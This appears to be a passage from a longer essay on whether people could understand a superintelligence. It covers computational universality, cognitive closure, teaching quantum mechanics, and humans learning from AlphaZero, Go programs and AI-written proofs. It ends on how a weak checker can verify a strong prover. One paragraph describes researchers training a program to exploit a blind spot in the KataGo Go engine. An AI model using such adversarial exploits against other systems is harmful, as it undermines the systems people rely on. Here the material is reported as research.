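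Kelly points out that real people also lack the unlimited time and memory that the theorem requires. Paper and computers extend memory, but a person still has to take in the explanation. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day gets through about 2.6 billion words in 60 years. One reader could never finish a longer explanation, however clear each sentence was.

Some facts have no explanation shorter than the facts themselves. There are 2^*n* different strings of *n* binary digits, but fewer than 2^(*n*−10) possible descriptions that are more than ten digits shorter, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten digits. The world is far more orderly than a typical string, or science would be impossible, but nobody can guarantee that everything a superintelligence finds useful will have an explanation short enough for a person to follow in a lifetime.

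Humanity doesn't seem to be limited to what one person can master. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite symmetries, runs to more than 10,000 pages by about 100 authors. Hardly anyone has mastered all of it. Mathematicians rely on it anyway, although each of them has to trust other people for most of it.

### Speed and quality

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes speed superintelligence from quality superintelligence. The first does what a human mind does, but much faster. The second is at least as fast as a person and also much better at thinking, as people are better at it than elephants or chimpanzees. More time wouldn't close the gap in quality, because animals lack some of the abilities they would need, such as complex language. Aaronson's slow-motion argument works best against the speed kind. A universal machine can also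 run the better mind's program, but the example of the dog with the tape shows that whoever carries out the steps may gain little from it.

The quality of thinking can matter more than a very large difference in speed. To find a name in an alphabetical list of a million, a person can open the list in the middle, discard the half that can't contain the name, and repeat, which takes about 20 looks. A machine that reads from the top needs 500,000 looks on average. Even if it works 10,000 times as fast, the person finishes first on average, because the machine's search takes as long as 50 of the person's looks.

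Anyone can learn the halving method in a minute, though. A better way of thinking can be very hard to find but easy to teach, and then the gap in quality closes once the better mind explains it. The animal comparison depends on the other case, where the method only works in a brain that the weaker creature doesn't have. A dog can't learn the halving method, however slowly it is taught. How much of a superintelligence's advantage would be teachable is an empirical question, and we can't answer it from the theorem about computers or the analogy with animals.

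The physicist Stephen Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), tries to describe what the extra quality might be. He agrees that the threshold for general computation is low, but thinks this is largely irrelevant because brains don't work that way. Their memory is fixed, an adult can keep only about five to seven items in mind while thinking, and people can't run code in their heads. Brains turn large amounts of sensory data into a few decisions, and they need shortcuts to do it.

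An astronomer can use a formula to find where a planet will be in a century without tracing its path day by day. For many other processes, including some simple computer programs, Wolfram holds that the only general way to learn the outcome is to run every step, a property he calls computational irreducibility. Such processes always contain some regularities that let a mind jump ahead, and he thinks of science as a search for them. A bigger brain could hold more of these regularities at once. Human languages have around 30,000 common words, while a bigger brain might use millions and say in one word what takes people a nested phrase. It could also control more things at the same time. People could fly helicopters but couldn't fly quadcopters until digital controllers handled most of the control.

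Wolfram expects such a mind to be partly comprehensible. It could probably give people a rough, "explain-like-I'm-5" version of its thoughts, but they would not grasp many of its concepts, like a dog that hears people discuss philosophy and catches an occasional "sit" or "fetch". His own experience gives some support to both points. After decades of designing a programming language, he finds that most higher abstractions don't feel different in structure once understood, and that ideas that once seemed abstruse now take only education to understand. But combinators, a notation more than a century old in which even addition becomes pure structure, are still almost impenetrable to most people.

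He suspects that combinators would be beyond any brain-like system, however large. A superintelligence would also have to run an irreducible process step by step, so it would be far ahead of people only where shortcuts exist.

This picture is more believable than the idea that we would understand a superintelligence as little as a dog understands us, or that we would merely think more slowly than it does, but it is mostly conjecture. Wolfram points to thresholds at which neural networks gain new abilities as they grow, but some of these thresholds result from how researchers score the tests. He has no measurement of how many concepts a mind needs before another can no longer follow it.

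### Whether the ceiling is real

Wolpert questions the result Aaronson relies on. People express science and mathematics in human language, as finite strings of symbols that suit a creature with a working memory of about seven items. Wolpert suspects that human science and mathematics therefore capture only a small part of reality. If so, the Church–Turing thesis, that no possible machine can compute anything a Turing machine can't, might be a fact about what people can conceive rather than about what exists.

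Mathematicians can at least define machines stronger than a Turing machine. No Turing machine can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. In 1939 Turing described a machine with an "oracle" that supplies these answers. That machine can't solve the same problem for machines like itself. A stronger oracle could, but it would leave a similar problem unsolved, and so would every oracle after it. Nobody knows of any physical process that would work as an oracle, but Aaronson's ceiling depends on the absence of such a process as well as on mathematics.

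The objection matters less for AI than for reality as a whole. A superintelligence running on ordinary chips would be a Turing machine, however clever it was, so it would have the same upper limit as people. Wolpert's worry would apply to it only if it discovered new physics and built something more powerful than a Turing machine. He does mention two possible ways around human limits, contact with aliens and a hyper-computer that could investigate what its makers can't comprehend. Otherwise, his argument suggests that people and superintelligent machines might share some blind spots, which is a different claim from Vinge's.

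### A threshold that people may already have crossed

Universality is a claim about a phase transition, and it is better defined than most claims about superintelligence. The transition is in the set of problems a machine can eventually solve. This set grows in a few steps as the machine gets better ways to store and retrieve what it has written. It reaches its maximum when the machine can imitate any other machine, and nothing added after that makes it larger. If Aaronson and Deutsch are right, people are already past this transition, and a superintelligence would be on the same side of it as they are.

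The amount of work a machine does in a day doesn't jump when the machine crosses the threshold of universality. Rogozhin's 22-rule Turing machine is as universal as the largest data center, but it would take a very long time to do a small multiplication. A superintelligence could therefore transform what gets done in the world without any new transition in what minds can understand.

It is also unclear whether people became universal on their own or only with the help of tools. Turing modeled his machine on a human clerk working with pencil and paper. The paper is essential, because a person with seven items in mind and nothing to write on is closer to the comma counter. On that reading, people became universal when they learned to write, about five thousand years ago, though their brains had hardly changed for far longer than that. Deutsch would put the change earlier, when people first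 began to create explanations. If tools made people universal, better tools might also help them follow a mind more capable than their own, at least where its reasons are short enough to write down.

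## Learning quantum mechanics

People have learned quantum mechanics, the theory of light, atoms and their parts, even though ordinary imagination can't follow it. Physicists worked out its modern form in 1925 and 1926, and engineers now rely on it to design computer chips and medical scanners. Some writers cite it as evidence that people could understand a superintelligence, because people mastered the theory with brains that evolved long before anyone needed to know about atoms. Others cite it as evidence against this, because many physicists who use the theory every day say they don't really understand it. A simple experiment shows why the theory is so hard to understand.

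### One photon and two paths

In a Mach–Zehnder interferometer, a source sends photons, the smallest units of light, one at a time toward a half-silvered mirror, which reflects half of the light and lets the other half through. An upper path and a lower path lead from this mirror, and ordinary mirrors bring them together at a second half-silvered mirror, which has a detector at each of its two exits. Each photon sets off only one detector.

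*Interactive tutorial to improve student understanding of single photon experiments* (Marshman and Singh, 2016) describes a setup with two equally long paths, in which every photon arrives at detector 1 and none at detector 2. Someone who thinks of a photon as a tiny ball will expect each detector to receive half of the photons, because a ball would take either path with equal chance and then leave by either exit with equal chance.

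Physicists calculate this result by giving each path an amplitude, a number that can be negative. The chance of an event is the square of its amplitude.

1. The photon starts with an amplitude of 1. The first half-silvered mirror splits this into two amplitudes of size 0.707, because 0.707 squared is one half.
2. Reflection can reverse the sign of an amplitude. Just before the paths meet, the upper one has an amplitude of +0.707 and the lower one −0.707.
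3. The last mirror multiplies each amplitude by 0.707 again. The upper path contributes +0.5 at both detectors. The lower path contributes −0.5 at detector 2, but another change of sign makes its contribution +0.5 at detector 1.
4. The amplitudes at each detector add up before anyone squares them. Detector 1 has 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, a chance of 100 percent. Detector 2 has 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

An obstacle placed in the lower path absorbs half of the photons. Only the upper path's amplitude of 0.5 remains at each detector, so each receives a quarter of the photons. Blocking the lower path makes photons arrive at detector 2, which received none when both paths were open.

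Tiny balls could not do this. A quarter of them would reach detector 2 by the upper path and another quarter by the lower path, so it should receive half when both paths are open. Chances are never negative, so they can't cancel each other as amplitudes can.

| Arrangement | Tiny balls (detectors 1 and 2) | Quantum mechanics (detectors 1 and 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Both paths open | 50% and 50% | 100% and 0% |
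| One path blocked | 25% and 25% | 25% and 25% |
| Last half-silvered mirror removed | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% |
| Upper path delayed by a quarter of a wavelength | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% |
| Upper path delayed by half a wavelength | 50% and 50% | 0% and 100% |

For any delay, the share of photons at detector 1 is (1 + cos *φ*)/2, where *φ* is the delay expressed as an angle, with a full wavelength equal to 360 degrees. A reader who has followed the arithmetic can now predict all these results, but probably can't picture what a photon does between the mirrors.

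### Problems and mysteries

The philosopher Colin McGinn has made the most detailed case for cognitive closure. In 1989 he defined a kind of mind as closed to something if it can't form the concepts needed to grasp it. A dog, for example, is closed to the properties of electrons. McGinn thinks people are closed to how brains produce consciousness, and to the answers to other old philosophical problems such as free will and the nature of the self. He thinks these problems have ordinary scientific answers, which a different kind of mind might find. People understand things by breaking them into parts and finding the laws by which the parts combine, and he suspects consciousness can't be explained that way.

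The linguist Noam Chomsky similarly separates problems, which people haven't solved but could, from mysteries, which they never will. He calls the existence of such limits a truism for anyone who accepts that the brain is a biological organ. Even if he is right, that doesn't tell us which questions are mysteries.

*Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) argues that McGinn confuses two meanings of "understand". One is having an accurate theory of some part of the world. The other is finding that a theory makes sense, which is possible even if the theory is false. Astronomers understood Ptolemy's system, for example, although it wrongly had the Sun going around the Earth. Physicists have an accurate theory of the photon, but perhaps nobody can grasp it intuitively. Richard Feynman, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on quantum theory, said that "nobody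 understands quantum mechanics".

McGinn's main evidence for closure is how bewildering the problem of consciousness is. He writes that "the head spins in theoretical disarray". Vlerick and Boudry reply that this bewilderment shows at most that people could not grasp the true theory intuitively. It doesn't show that they could never find it, because physicists found quantum mechanics and are still bewildered by it.

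The reply succeeds against this argument, but Vlerick and Boudry admit that it doesn't prove people can explain consciousness. The comparison with physics is also rather loose, because by 1925 physicists had decades of exact measurements that a correct theory had to reproduce. Nobody can measure conscious experience that way, so researchers who are bewildered by it can't rely on calculation instead.

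### How tools extended the mind

In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) developed this reply, using quantum mechanics as their test case. They distinguish representational access, the ability to build an accurate theory of something, from imaginative understanding, an immediate, intuitive grasp of what a theory says. One of their examples is the tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube. A person can count its edges without being able to picture it. Sliding a cube along a fourth direction doubles its 12 edges to 24, and each of its 8 corners traces out a new edge, for a total of 32.

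Boudry and colleagues also object that pessimists usually discuss a single brain working without help. People can't see ultraviolet light, but they can build cameras that record it, and tools extend thinking too. If people do reach a limit, Boudry and colleagues expect it to be soft, with each step taking more effort than the last but none being impossible, rather than a hard limit that nobody can get past.

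Mathematics was the most important tool in quantum mechanics. In 1925 Werner Heisenberg described atoms with tables of numbers that gave different results when he multiplied them in a different order. His colleague Max Born recognized these tables as matrices, which mathematicians had been studying since the 1850s for other reasons. Physicists could then use the rules for matrices to work out what they could not picture.

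However, the mathematics doesn't determine a picture of what is going on. Boudry and colleagues point out that physicists can make the same predictions using Wigner functions, which resemble ordinary probability tables except that some entries are negative. Wigner functions suggest a different picture, and the predictions give no reason to prefer either one.

Metaphors helped to build some intuition. For example, a very short sound has no definite pitch, because it takes several vibrations to establish one. Similarly, any wave confined to a very small region has no definite wavelength. In quantum mechanics, a particle's momentum depends on its wavelength, so a particle confined to a very small region can't have a definite momentum. This is Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, a famous oddity that the comparison with sound makes fairly natural. The wave metaphor fails when a photon reaches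 a detector, because the photon always arrives whole.

One metaphor can also build on another. Ernest Rutherford compared the atom to the solar system, which had itself once been hard to understand. Isaac Newton had explained orbits by imagining a cannon on a mountain that fires a ball so fast that it never lands. Physics students still learn Rutherford's model, find out where it fails, and move on to better ones. According to Boudry and colleagues, beginners have to trust the mathematics, but experts often sense that an answer is wrong before they can say why.

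Physicists also divide the work among many people, as mathematicians did with the finite simple groups. Probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle found in 2012 at the CERN laboratory near Geneva.

To show how misleading it can be to consider the brain alone, Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens would have found creatures who knew only medium-sized objects moving at low speeds, and might have concluded that these creatures could never understand wave functions. They would have been wrong, even though human biology has hardly changed since. The example gives a good reason not to judge a mind by what it has done so far. But the history of science records only the theories people managed to find, so it would look like a series of successes even if there were many others they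 could never find.

### Who has to prove what

Boudry and colleagues conclude that anyone who calls something a permanent mystery bears the burden of proving that no combination of tools, including ones not yet invented, would bring people closer to an answer. They are right that McGinn's claim is less modest than it sounds. To be sure that people will never explain consciousness, he would need to know a great deal about consciousness, the human mind, and why the mind can't grasp consciousness.

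However, this standard is almost impossible to meet. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that certain tools will never do a job. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no method using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge can divide every angle into three equal parts. This was possible because the rules of geometry define exactly what the two instruments can do. Nobody can define exactly what future tools will do for human thought, so we should expect pessimists to fail to prove a limit whether or not one exists. Their failure is not evidence that people can understand everything.

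Boudry and colleagues accept that some parts of reality may stay closed to human understanding, and say only that it is too early to declare any particular part closed. They also quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who points out that people who name a question they can't answer have given researchers something to investigate. This is a fair reply to McGinn, who names the questions he thinks people can't answer, but not to Wolpert, who worries about questions that people can't even ask.

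A soft limit could also matter as much as a hard one if AI systems keep changing while people study them. If people needed 30 years to understand a system but developers replaced it every year, human understanding would never catch up.

### What students learn

Marshman and Singh tested 44 undergraduates and 45 doctoral students in physics who had been given ordinary lessons on the interferometer. They asked whether half of the light would reach each detector when both paths were open, and 66 percent of the undergraduates and 56 percent of the doctoral students wrongly said yes.

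Some students accepted that the photon interferes with itself but explained it incorrectly. About a third of the undergraduates thought the photon split into two photons, each with half the energy. That can't be right, because halving a photon's energy doubles its wavelength, and the light leaves the device with the same wavelength it had when it entered.

The students then worked through a tutorial in which they predicted what would happen and checked their predictions in a simulation. It taught them to ask whether a photon's arrival at a detector would reveal which path it had taken. If so, the paths don't interfere. After the tutorial, the share who expected half of the light at each detector fell to 21 percent among undergraduates and 36 percent among doctoral students. On another question, about 40 percent of each group had thought that a detector placed in one path would not affect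 the interference. After the tutorial, none of the undergraduates and 7 percent of the doctoral students still did.

The study compared the same classes before and after the tutorial, without a control group. The final test counted toward the undergraduates' grades but not the doctoral students', which may be why the doctoral students improved less. In the first year, the question about the two detectors also described an ordinary beam of light, which classical wave theory can explain. Some of the wrong answers therefore came from trouble with waves rather than with quantum mechanics. Still, *Characterization of Upper-Level Undergraduate Quantum Mechanics Courses in the U.S* (2025) reports that other studies have also found that tutorials and simulations improve students' understanding.

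These students gained something between calculation and imaginative understanding. They could use a rule about paths to predict the outcome of a new arrangement without doing the arithmetic. The rule doesn't describe what a photon looks like between the mirrors, and the tests didn't cover that.

### What physicists still disagree about

For a century, physicists have agreed on how to use quantum mechanics, but they still disagree about what it describes. Scientific American's *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* presents the results of a 2025 survey by the journal *Nature* of more than 1,100 researchers, mostly physicists. One question was about an experiment much like the one with the photon, in which an electron can pass through either of two slits. Asked whether the electron goes through both when nobody observes it on its way, 31 percent of respondents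 said yes, 14 percent said no, and 48 percent said the question was meaningless.

Their answers partly reflect their interpretations of the theory. The Copenhagen interpretation, in which a particle has no definite position until someone measures it, was the most popular, with 36 percent. Another 15 percent chose the many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible outcome happens, each in its own branch of the universe. Seven percent preferred a theory in which a particle always follows a definite path, guided by a wave. Only 24 percent of respondents thought their favorite interpretation was correct. The others considered it adequate, or useful in some circumstances.

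In a newer poll, reported in *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026), 35.7 percent of 1,675 respondents chose Copenhagen and 11 percent chose many-worlds, fewer than chose "no opinion." Anyone could answer the poll online, so its percentages may not be typical of physicists, but its figure for Copenhagen is almost the same as *Nature*'s.

There is little sign that time will settle the disagreement. *Has Anything Changed?* (2025) recounts a 1997 poll of 48 people at a quantum mechanics workshop, in which Copenhagen also came first, with 27 percent. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) breaks down *Nature*'s results by career stage and finds a similar diversity of views in every generation, which suggests that the disagreement isn't just left over from older physicists.

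Many physicists may not need an answer. Renato Renner, who studies the foundations of quantum mechanics in Zurich, sees nothing wrong with colleagues who only calculate. "We wouldn't have a quantum computer if everyone was like me," he told *Nature*.

Vlerick and Boudry count a limit on understanding as cognitive closure only if it comes from the mind rather than from its circumstances. The edge of the visible universe is a limit of circumstances, because nobody can see beyond it, however intelligent they are. The disagreement over how to interpret quantum mechanics may not be evidence that people have reached a limit of their minds, though a pessimist could take it that way. The main interpretations make broadly the same predictions, and if no possible experiment could tell them apart, a superintelligence would have no evidence to choose between them either.

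People may also be missing an idea that a better mind would find. Robert Spekkens, a physicist at the Perimeter Institute in Canada, expects the correct interpretation to be recognizable by its coherence once found. In the 1960s John Bell devised a test of all theories in which particles have definite properties before anyone measures them and only their immediate surroundings can influence them. Experiments have since ruled these theories out. So people can learn that a picture is wrong even when they haven't agreed on another to replace it.

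### The same analogy used the other way

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that people will be "like high-schoolers stuck on Newtonian physics" while superintelligence explores quantum mechanics. He also predicts that it will write code too complicated for any human to understand, even if the AI spent decades explaining it.

These two predictions don't fit together. A high-school student who knows only Newton's laws can learn to calculate what happens in an interferometer within a few years. Physicists took 25 years to get from Max Planck's idea of the quantum in 1900 to the modern theory, but undergraduates now learn its basics in a course or two. The analogy therefore suggests a gap that good teaching could close. Aschenbrenner may still be right about the code, but to support that claim he would need an example in which teaching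 fails however long it lasts.

Quantum mechanics was also unusually convenient to learn. Its laws don't change, a laboratory can send a billion identical photons through the same device, and another laboratory can repeat the experiment. Unlike a photon, a superintelligent system could read what people wrote about it and act differently as a result. People might also be able to observe the arrival of superintelligence only once.

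The basic rules of quantum mechanics are also short. Calculating what the interferometer does takes only a few multiplications and additions, and Schrödinger's equation, which describes how amplitudes change over time, fits on one line. The results of applying them can be far more complicated. Describing a particle with two possible states takes two amplitudes, but describing 50 such particles can take 2⁵⁰, about a million billion, and describing 300 can take more amplitudes than there are atoms in the visible universe. Physicists can therefore know the rules for a large molecule and still be unable to calculate everything it will do.

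Neural networks pose a similar problem, since developers can look up every weight but rarely have a short description of what a large network does. Physicists found a short theory of the atom, but that doesn't show there is a short explanation of any particular superintelligence.

### What nobody described in 1890

People came to understand quantum mechanics only after evidence forced them to. Nobody had described the theory by 1890, although some of the evidence already existed. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, had published a formula that gave the exact colors of light emitted by hydrogen. In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson said that most of the great underlying principles of physics had probably been firmly established. Nobody could explain why Balmer's formula worked until Niels Bohr proposed his quantum model of the atom in 1913.

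Boudry and colleagues begin their paper by quoting Ludwig Boltzmann, who wrote in 1895 of "how awkward is the human mind in divining the nature of things" when it has no analogy with what people can see and touch. His remark was accurate about foresight but would have been too pessimistic as a forecast of what people could learn. He could not have guessed quantum mechanics, yet the theory was complete enough to teach about 30 years later.

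Once physicists had the theory, they could also use it to foresee some discoveries. In 1931, Paul Dirac used it to predict the positron, a positively charged counterpart of the electron, a year before Carl Anderson found one. But physicists couldn't use the theory to foresee what people would do with their new knowledge. Schrödinger's equation governs the electrons in a computer chip, yet physicists who learned it in 1926 couldn't have worked out from it that people would build such chips, or how the chips would change people's lives.

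## Learning from machines in chess, Go and mathematics

Physicists had to discover quantum mechanics without a teacher, but people studying chess, Go and, lately, parts of mathematics can learn from machines that already outperform nearly all of them. Although none of these machines is a superintelligence, researchers can observe what people learn from a more capable system, which Vinge and Wolfram had to imagine.

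### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, became stronger than any human chess player by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human players lacked, then tried to teach them to four top grandmasters. The journal *PNAS* published the work in 2025.

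AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a set of weights on those numbers, which gives every position a score. To find a concept, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had considered, and looked for the simplest weights that scored the chosen line higher. For example, if a position in the chosen line has the numbers 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5, and one in a rejected line has 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6, a positive weight on the first number alone is enough.

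Every strong player might already know a concept found this way, so the researchers filtered for novelty. They extracted one set of basic patterns from AlphaZero's games and another from human games, and kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns reproduced it more accurately than the human ones did. To check whether a concept could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on some positions that showed it strongly and tested that version on others. The concept passed if the weaker version's moves came to match the stronger version's.

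Each grandmaster first chose moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, then saw how AlphaZero would have continued from those positions, and finally chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves in the new positions than in the original ones.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. If none of the four grandmasters had learned anything, all four would still have improved by luck about one time in sixteen, ignoring ties. A player with a steady 40 percent chance of finding each move, tested on a dozen positions per stage, would also get two scores at least 25 percentage points apart by chance about three times in ten. There was no comparison group to show how much of the gain came from practice. The grandmasters also saw moves rather than explanations, so the test couldn't show whether they had grasped the idea behind AlphaZero's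 moves or a rule of thumb that picks the same ones.

The teachability filter limits the conclusion more than the number of players does. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is "not beyond human grasp", but they tested only concepts that a weaker neural network had already learned from a few examples, so the grandmasters never saw anything that can't be taught this way. The filter may also have removed ideas that people could learn, because the network couldn't be taught through verbal explanation. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn some of what a superhuman player knows, but not how much.

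### What Go players learned

Go players have left a much larger record. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016, and within a few years professionals could train at home with programs of similar strength. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analyzed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a superhuman program to estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program preferred. If the player's move gave a 48 percent chance and the program's gave 52 percent, the player's move was four percentage points worse.

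The quality of professional Go players' moves changed little for decades and then rose clearly after AlphaGo. They also departed from all previously recorded games more often, and their new moves tended to be better than earlier new moves. So they were doing more than repeating old human openings with fewer mistakes.

The players might still have been repeating the machine's openings. The program that graded their moves was the same kind professionals train with, so a player who memorized its choices would score well without understanding them. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) examined about 750,000 professional moves and found that players improved most early in the game and that their moves came to match the program's suggestions more closely. Memorization would produce both results, because early positions recur and later ones almost never do. But better judgment could also explain the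 early gains, because the opening is where judgment is hardest to replace with calculation.

An earlier study by Shin, Kim and Kim (2021) offers some evidence that Go professionals came to understand the machines' moves rather than just copy them. It suggests that they improved little from seeing AlphaGo's moves alone, which they could already have copied, and more once open programs showed them the expected continuations and the chance of winning after each. However, the open programs also gave them far more moves to memorize, so the study doesn't fully rule out imitation.

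People have also learned from a machine how to beat a superhuman Go program. In 2022, researchers trained a program to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program found that KataGo misjudges large groups of stones connected in a ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method well enough to win 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help.

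### Verified, surveyable and understood

Chess and Go players can judge advice by whether it helps them win. Mathematicians have a stricter standard, proof, but a proof can establish a theorem without explaining why it is true. They have argued about this since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that any flat map can be colored with four colors so that neighboring regions differ.

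Appel and Haken's plan is easy to follow. They supposed that some maps need five colors and considered the smallest such map. They then listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, at least one of which must appear in that map. For every arrangement, the computer showed that a map containing it could need five colors only if a smaller map did too. This contradicts the choice of the smallest map, so no map needs five colors. The checking took more than a thousand hours of computer time, and nobody could have done it by hand.

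A proof is verified once a reliable checker has gone through every step. It is surveyable if one person could read it all and follow it. People understand it when they can say which ideas make it work and use those ideas elsewhere. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof of the four-color theorem that software could check in full, which made it about as well verified as any theorem. It is still not surveyable, and it gives no short reason why four colors are enough. Conversely, experts understood the main ideas of Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's last theorem before anyone noticed a gap that took him more than a year to repair.

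The mathematician William Thurston thought the unease about the four-color proof came more from a desire to understand the theorem than from doubt that it was true. In a 1994 essay quoted in The New Indian Express's *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, he measured success in mathematics by whether mathematicians' work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about mathematics."

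### AI-written mathematics in 2026

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The problem concerns the standard equations for moving fluids. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a smooth flow can develop a singularity in finite time, meaning the equations break down at a definite moment. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, which would cost roughly $6–10 million at OpenAI's public prices.

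OpenAI published a 166-page manuscript and a version in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof. Mathematicians believe the result mainly because the Lean code passes this check. But Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the proof in the code does not correspond to the one in the manuscript. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and Hansen thinks the code solves the problem. The theorem is therefore probably true, but the software has not checked the proof in the manuscript, which is the one people have been trying to read.

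The manuscripts that followed are less reliable. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 of them, on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three the next day because a sign error in one had invalidated two others that depended on it. OpenAI also revised fourteen more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

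Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results in OpenAI's collection have Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the collection to be right or fixable, but some of the unverified proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve, because nobody can calculate the model's success rate without them.

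The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge and Claude produced in November is verified far more thoroughly than any of these. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean code. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement published the next day, describes four checks:

- experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean;
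- dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result;
- two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is the one in Mathlib;
- several checking programs, written by different people in different languages, accepted every step.

Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof if ordinary set theory is sound. Few human proofs have had such strong support. But a person who spent a minute on each line, eight hours every day, would need 97 years to read the checked proof.

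### What mathematicians have understood so far

Mathematicians say they have understood very little of the machines' proofs. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR in September that it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought the proof could help the field after serious rewriting, but complained that the paper doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. Terence Tao of UCLA said of the Riemann proof, "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did."

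Even Alpöge doesn't fully understand his proof. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that he chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps. In a footnote to his four-page announcement, he warned that his summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense." Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof in that state. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, defended Alpöge and wrote, "Now the work on RH can begin."

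These judgments date from the first days or weeks, so they don't show that people can't understand the proofs. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) distinguishes proofs that nobody has read from proofs that no human could understand in a lifetime. Its concern is the second kind, and nobody has yet shown that any of the 2026 proofs belongs to it. A large part of the difficulty may just be bad writing. Alpöge admits that his code "is full of garbage" that he should have removed, and he expects most of the argument to prove unnecessary once someone finds a simpler route.

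One measured difference between machine and human proofs is their use of lemmas, which are intermediate results that a mathematician proves once and then cites. If ten parts of a proof need the same 100-step argument, writing it out each time takes 1,000 steps, while proving it once and citing it ten times takes 110. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, found that AI-written proofs achieve 31 percent of the compression available to them, compared with 73 percent for proofs in Mathlib. Among proofs that don't call on automated tools, the gap narrows to 55 percent against 86 percent. A good lemma often contains an idea that readers can use elsewhere, so a proof with too few lemmas is harder to learn from as well as longer.

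*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared AI and human proofs of the propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. Measured by which earlier results each proof cites, AI runs were almost twice as similar to each other as AI proofs were to human ones. Changing the prompt didn't remove the difference, which was more likely to appear in propositions with more complex proofs. This suggests the gap could widen in advanced mathematics, though the *Elements* covers only elementary geometry and arithmetic, and people may still be able to understand proofs in an unfamiliar style.

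Human proofs can be hard to learn from too. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, says that the complete proof of the stability of black holes, to which he contributed, runs to well over 2,000 pages, and that he can think of no more important goal than finding a shorter, more conceptual one. He also compares two results about fifth-degree equations. In the 1820s Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula built from ordinary arithmetic and roots can solve them. A few years later Évariste Galois explained why by studying the symmetries of an equation's solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof, while Galois's theory transformed algebra. On this view, a conceptual explanation could eventually follow the machine proofs, as Galois's followed Abel's, but nobody can promise that it will.

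Mathematicians could foresee some consequences of the Riemann hypothesis without understanding why it was true. For decades they had expected it to be true, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* notes that hundreds of papers and books had explored what would follow if it was. They were much worse at predicting when it would be proved. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

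### How a weak checker can trust a strong prover

Lean needs a complete proof, but computer scientists have found that a checker that can ask questions needs much less. Suppose a color-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. The man hides the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same color, the friend could only guess, and would be right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. After 20 right answers, the man can be almost certain that the colors differ, though he still can't see the difference and doesn't know which ball is red.

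Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985. A later method, the sum-check protocol, lets someone confirm a total that would take far too long to add up. For example, a formula might have 50 variables, none raised to a power above three. The prover claims to know the sum of its values over all 2⁵⁰ (about a million billion) ways of setting the variables to 0 or 1. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number near 10²⁰.

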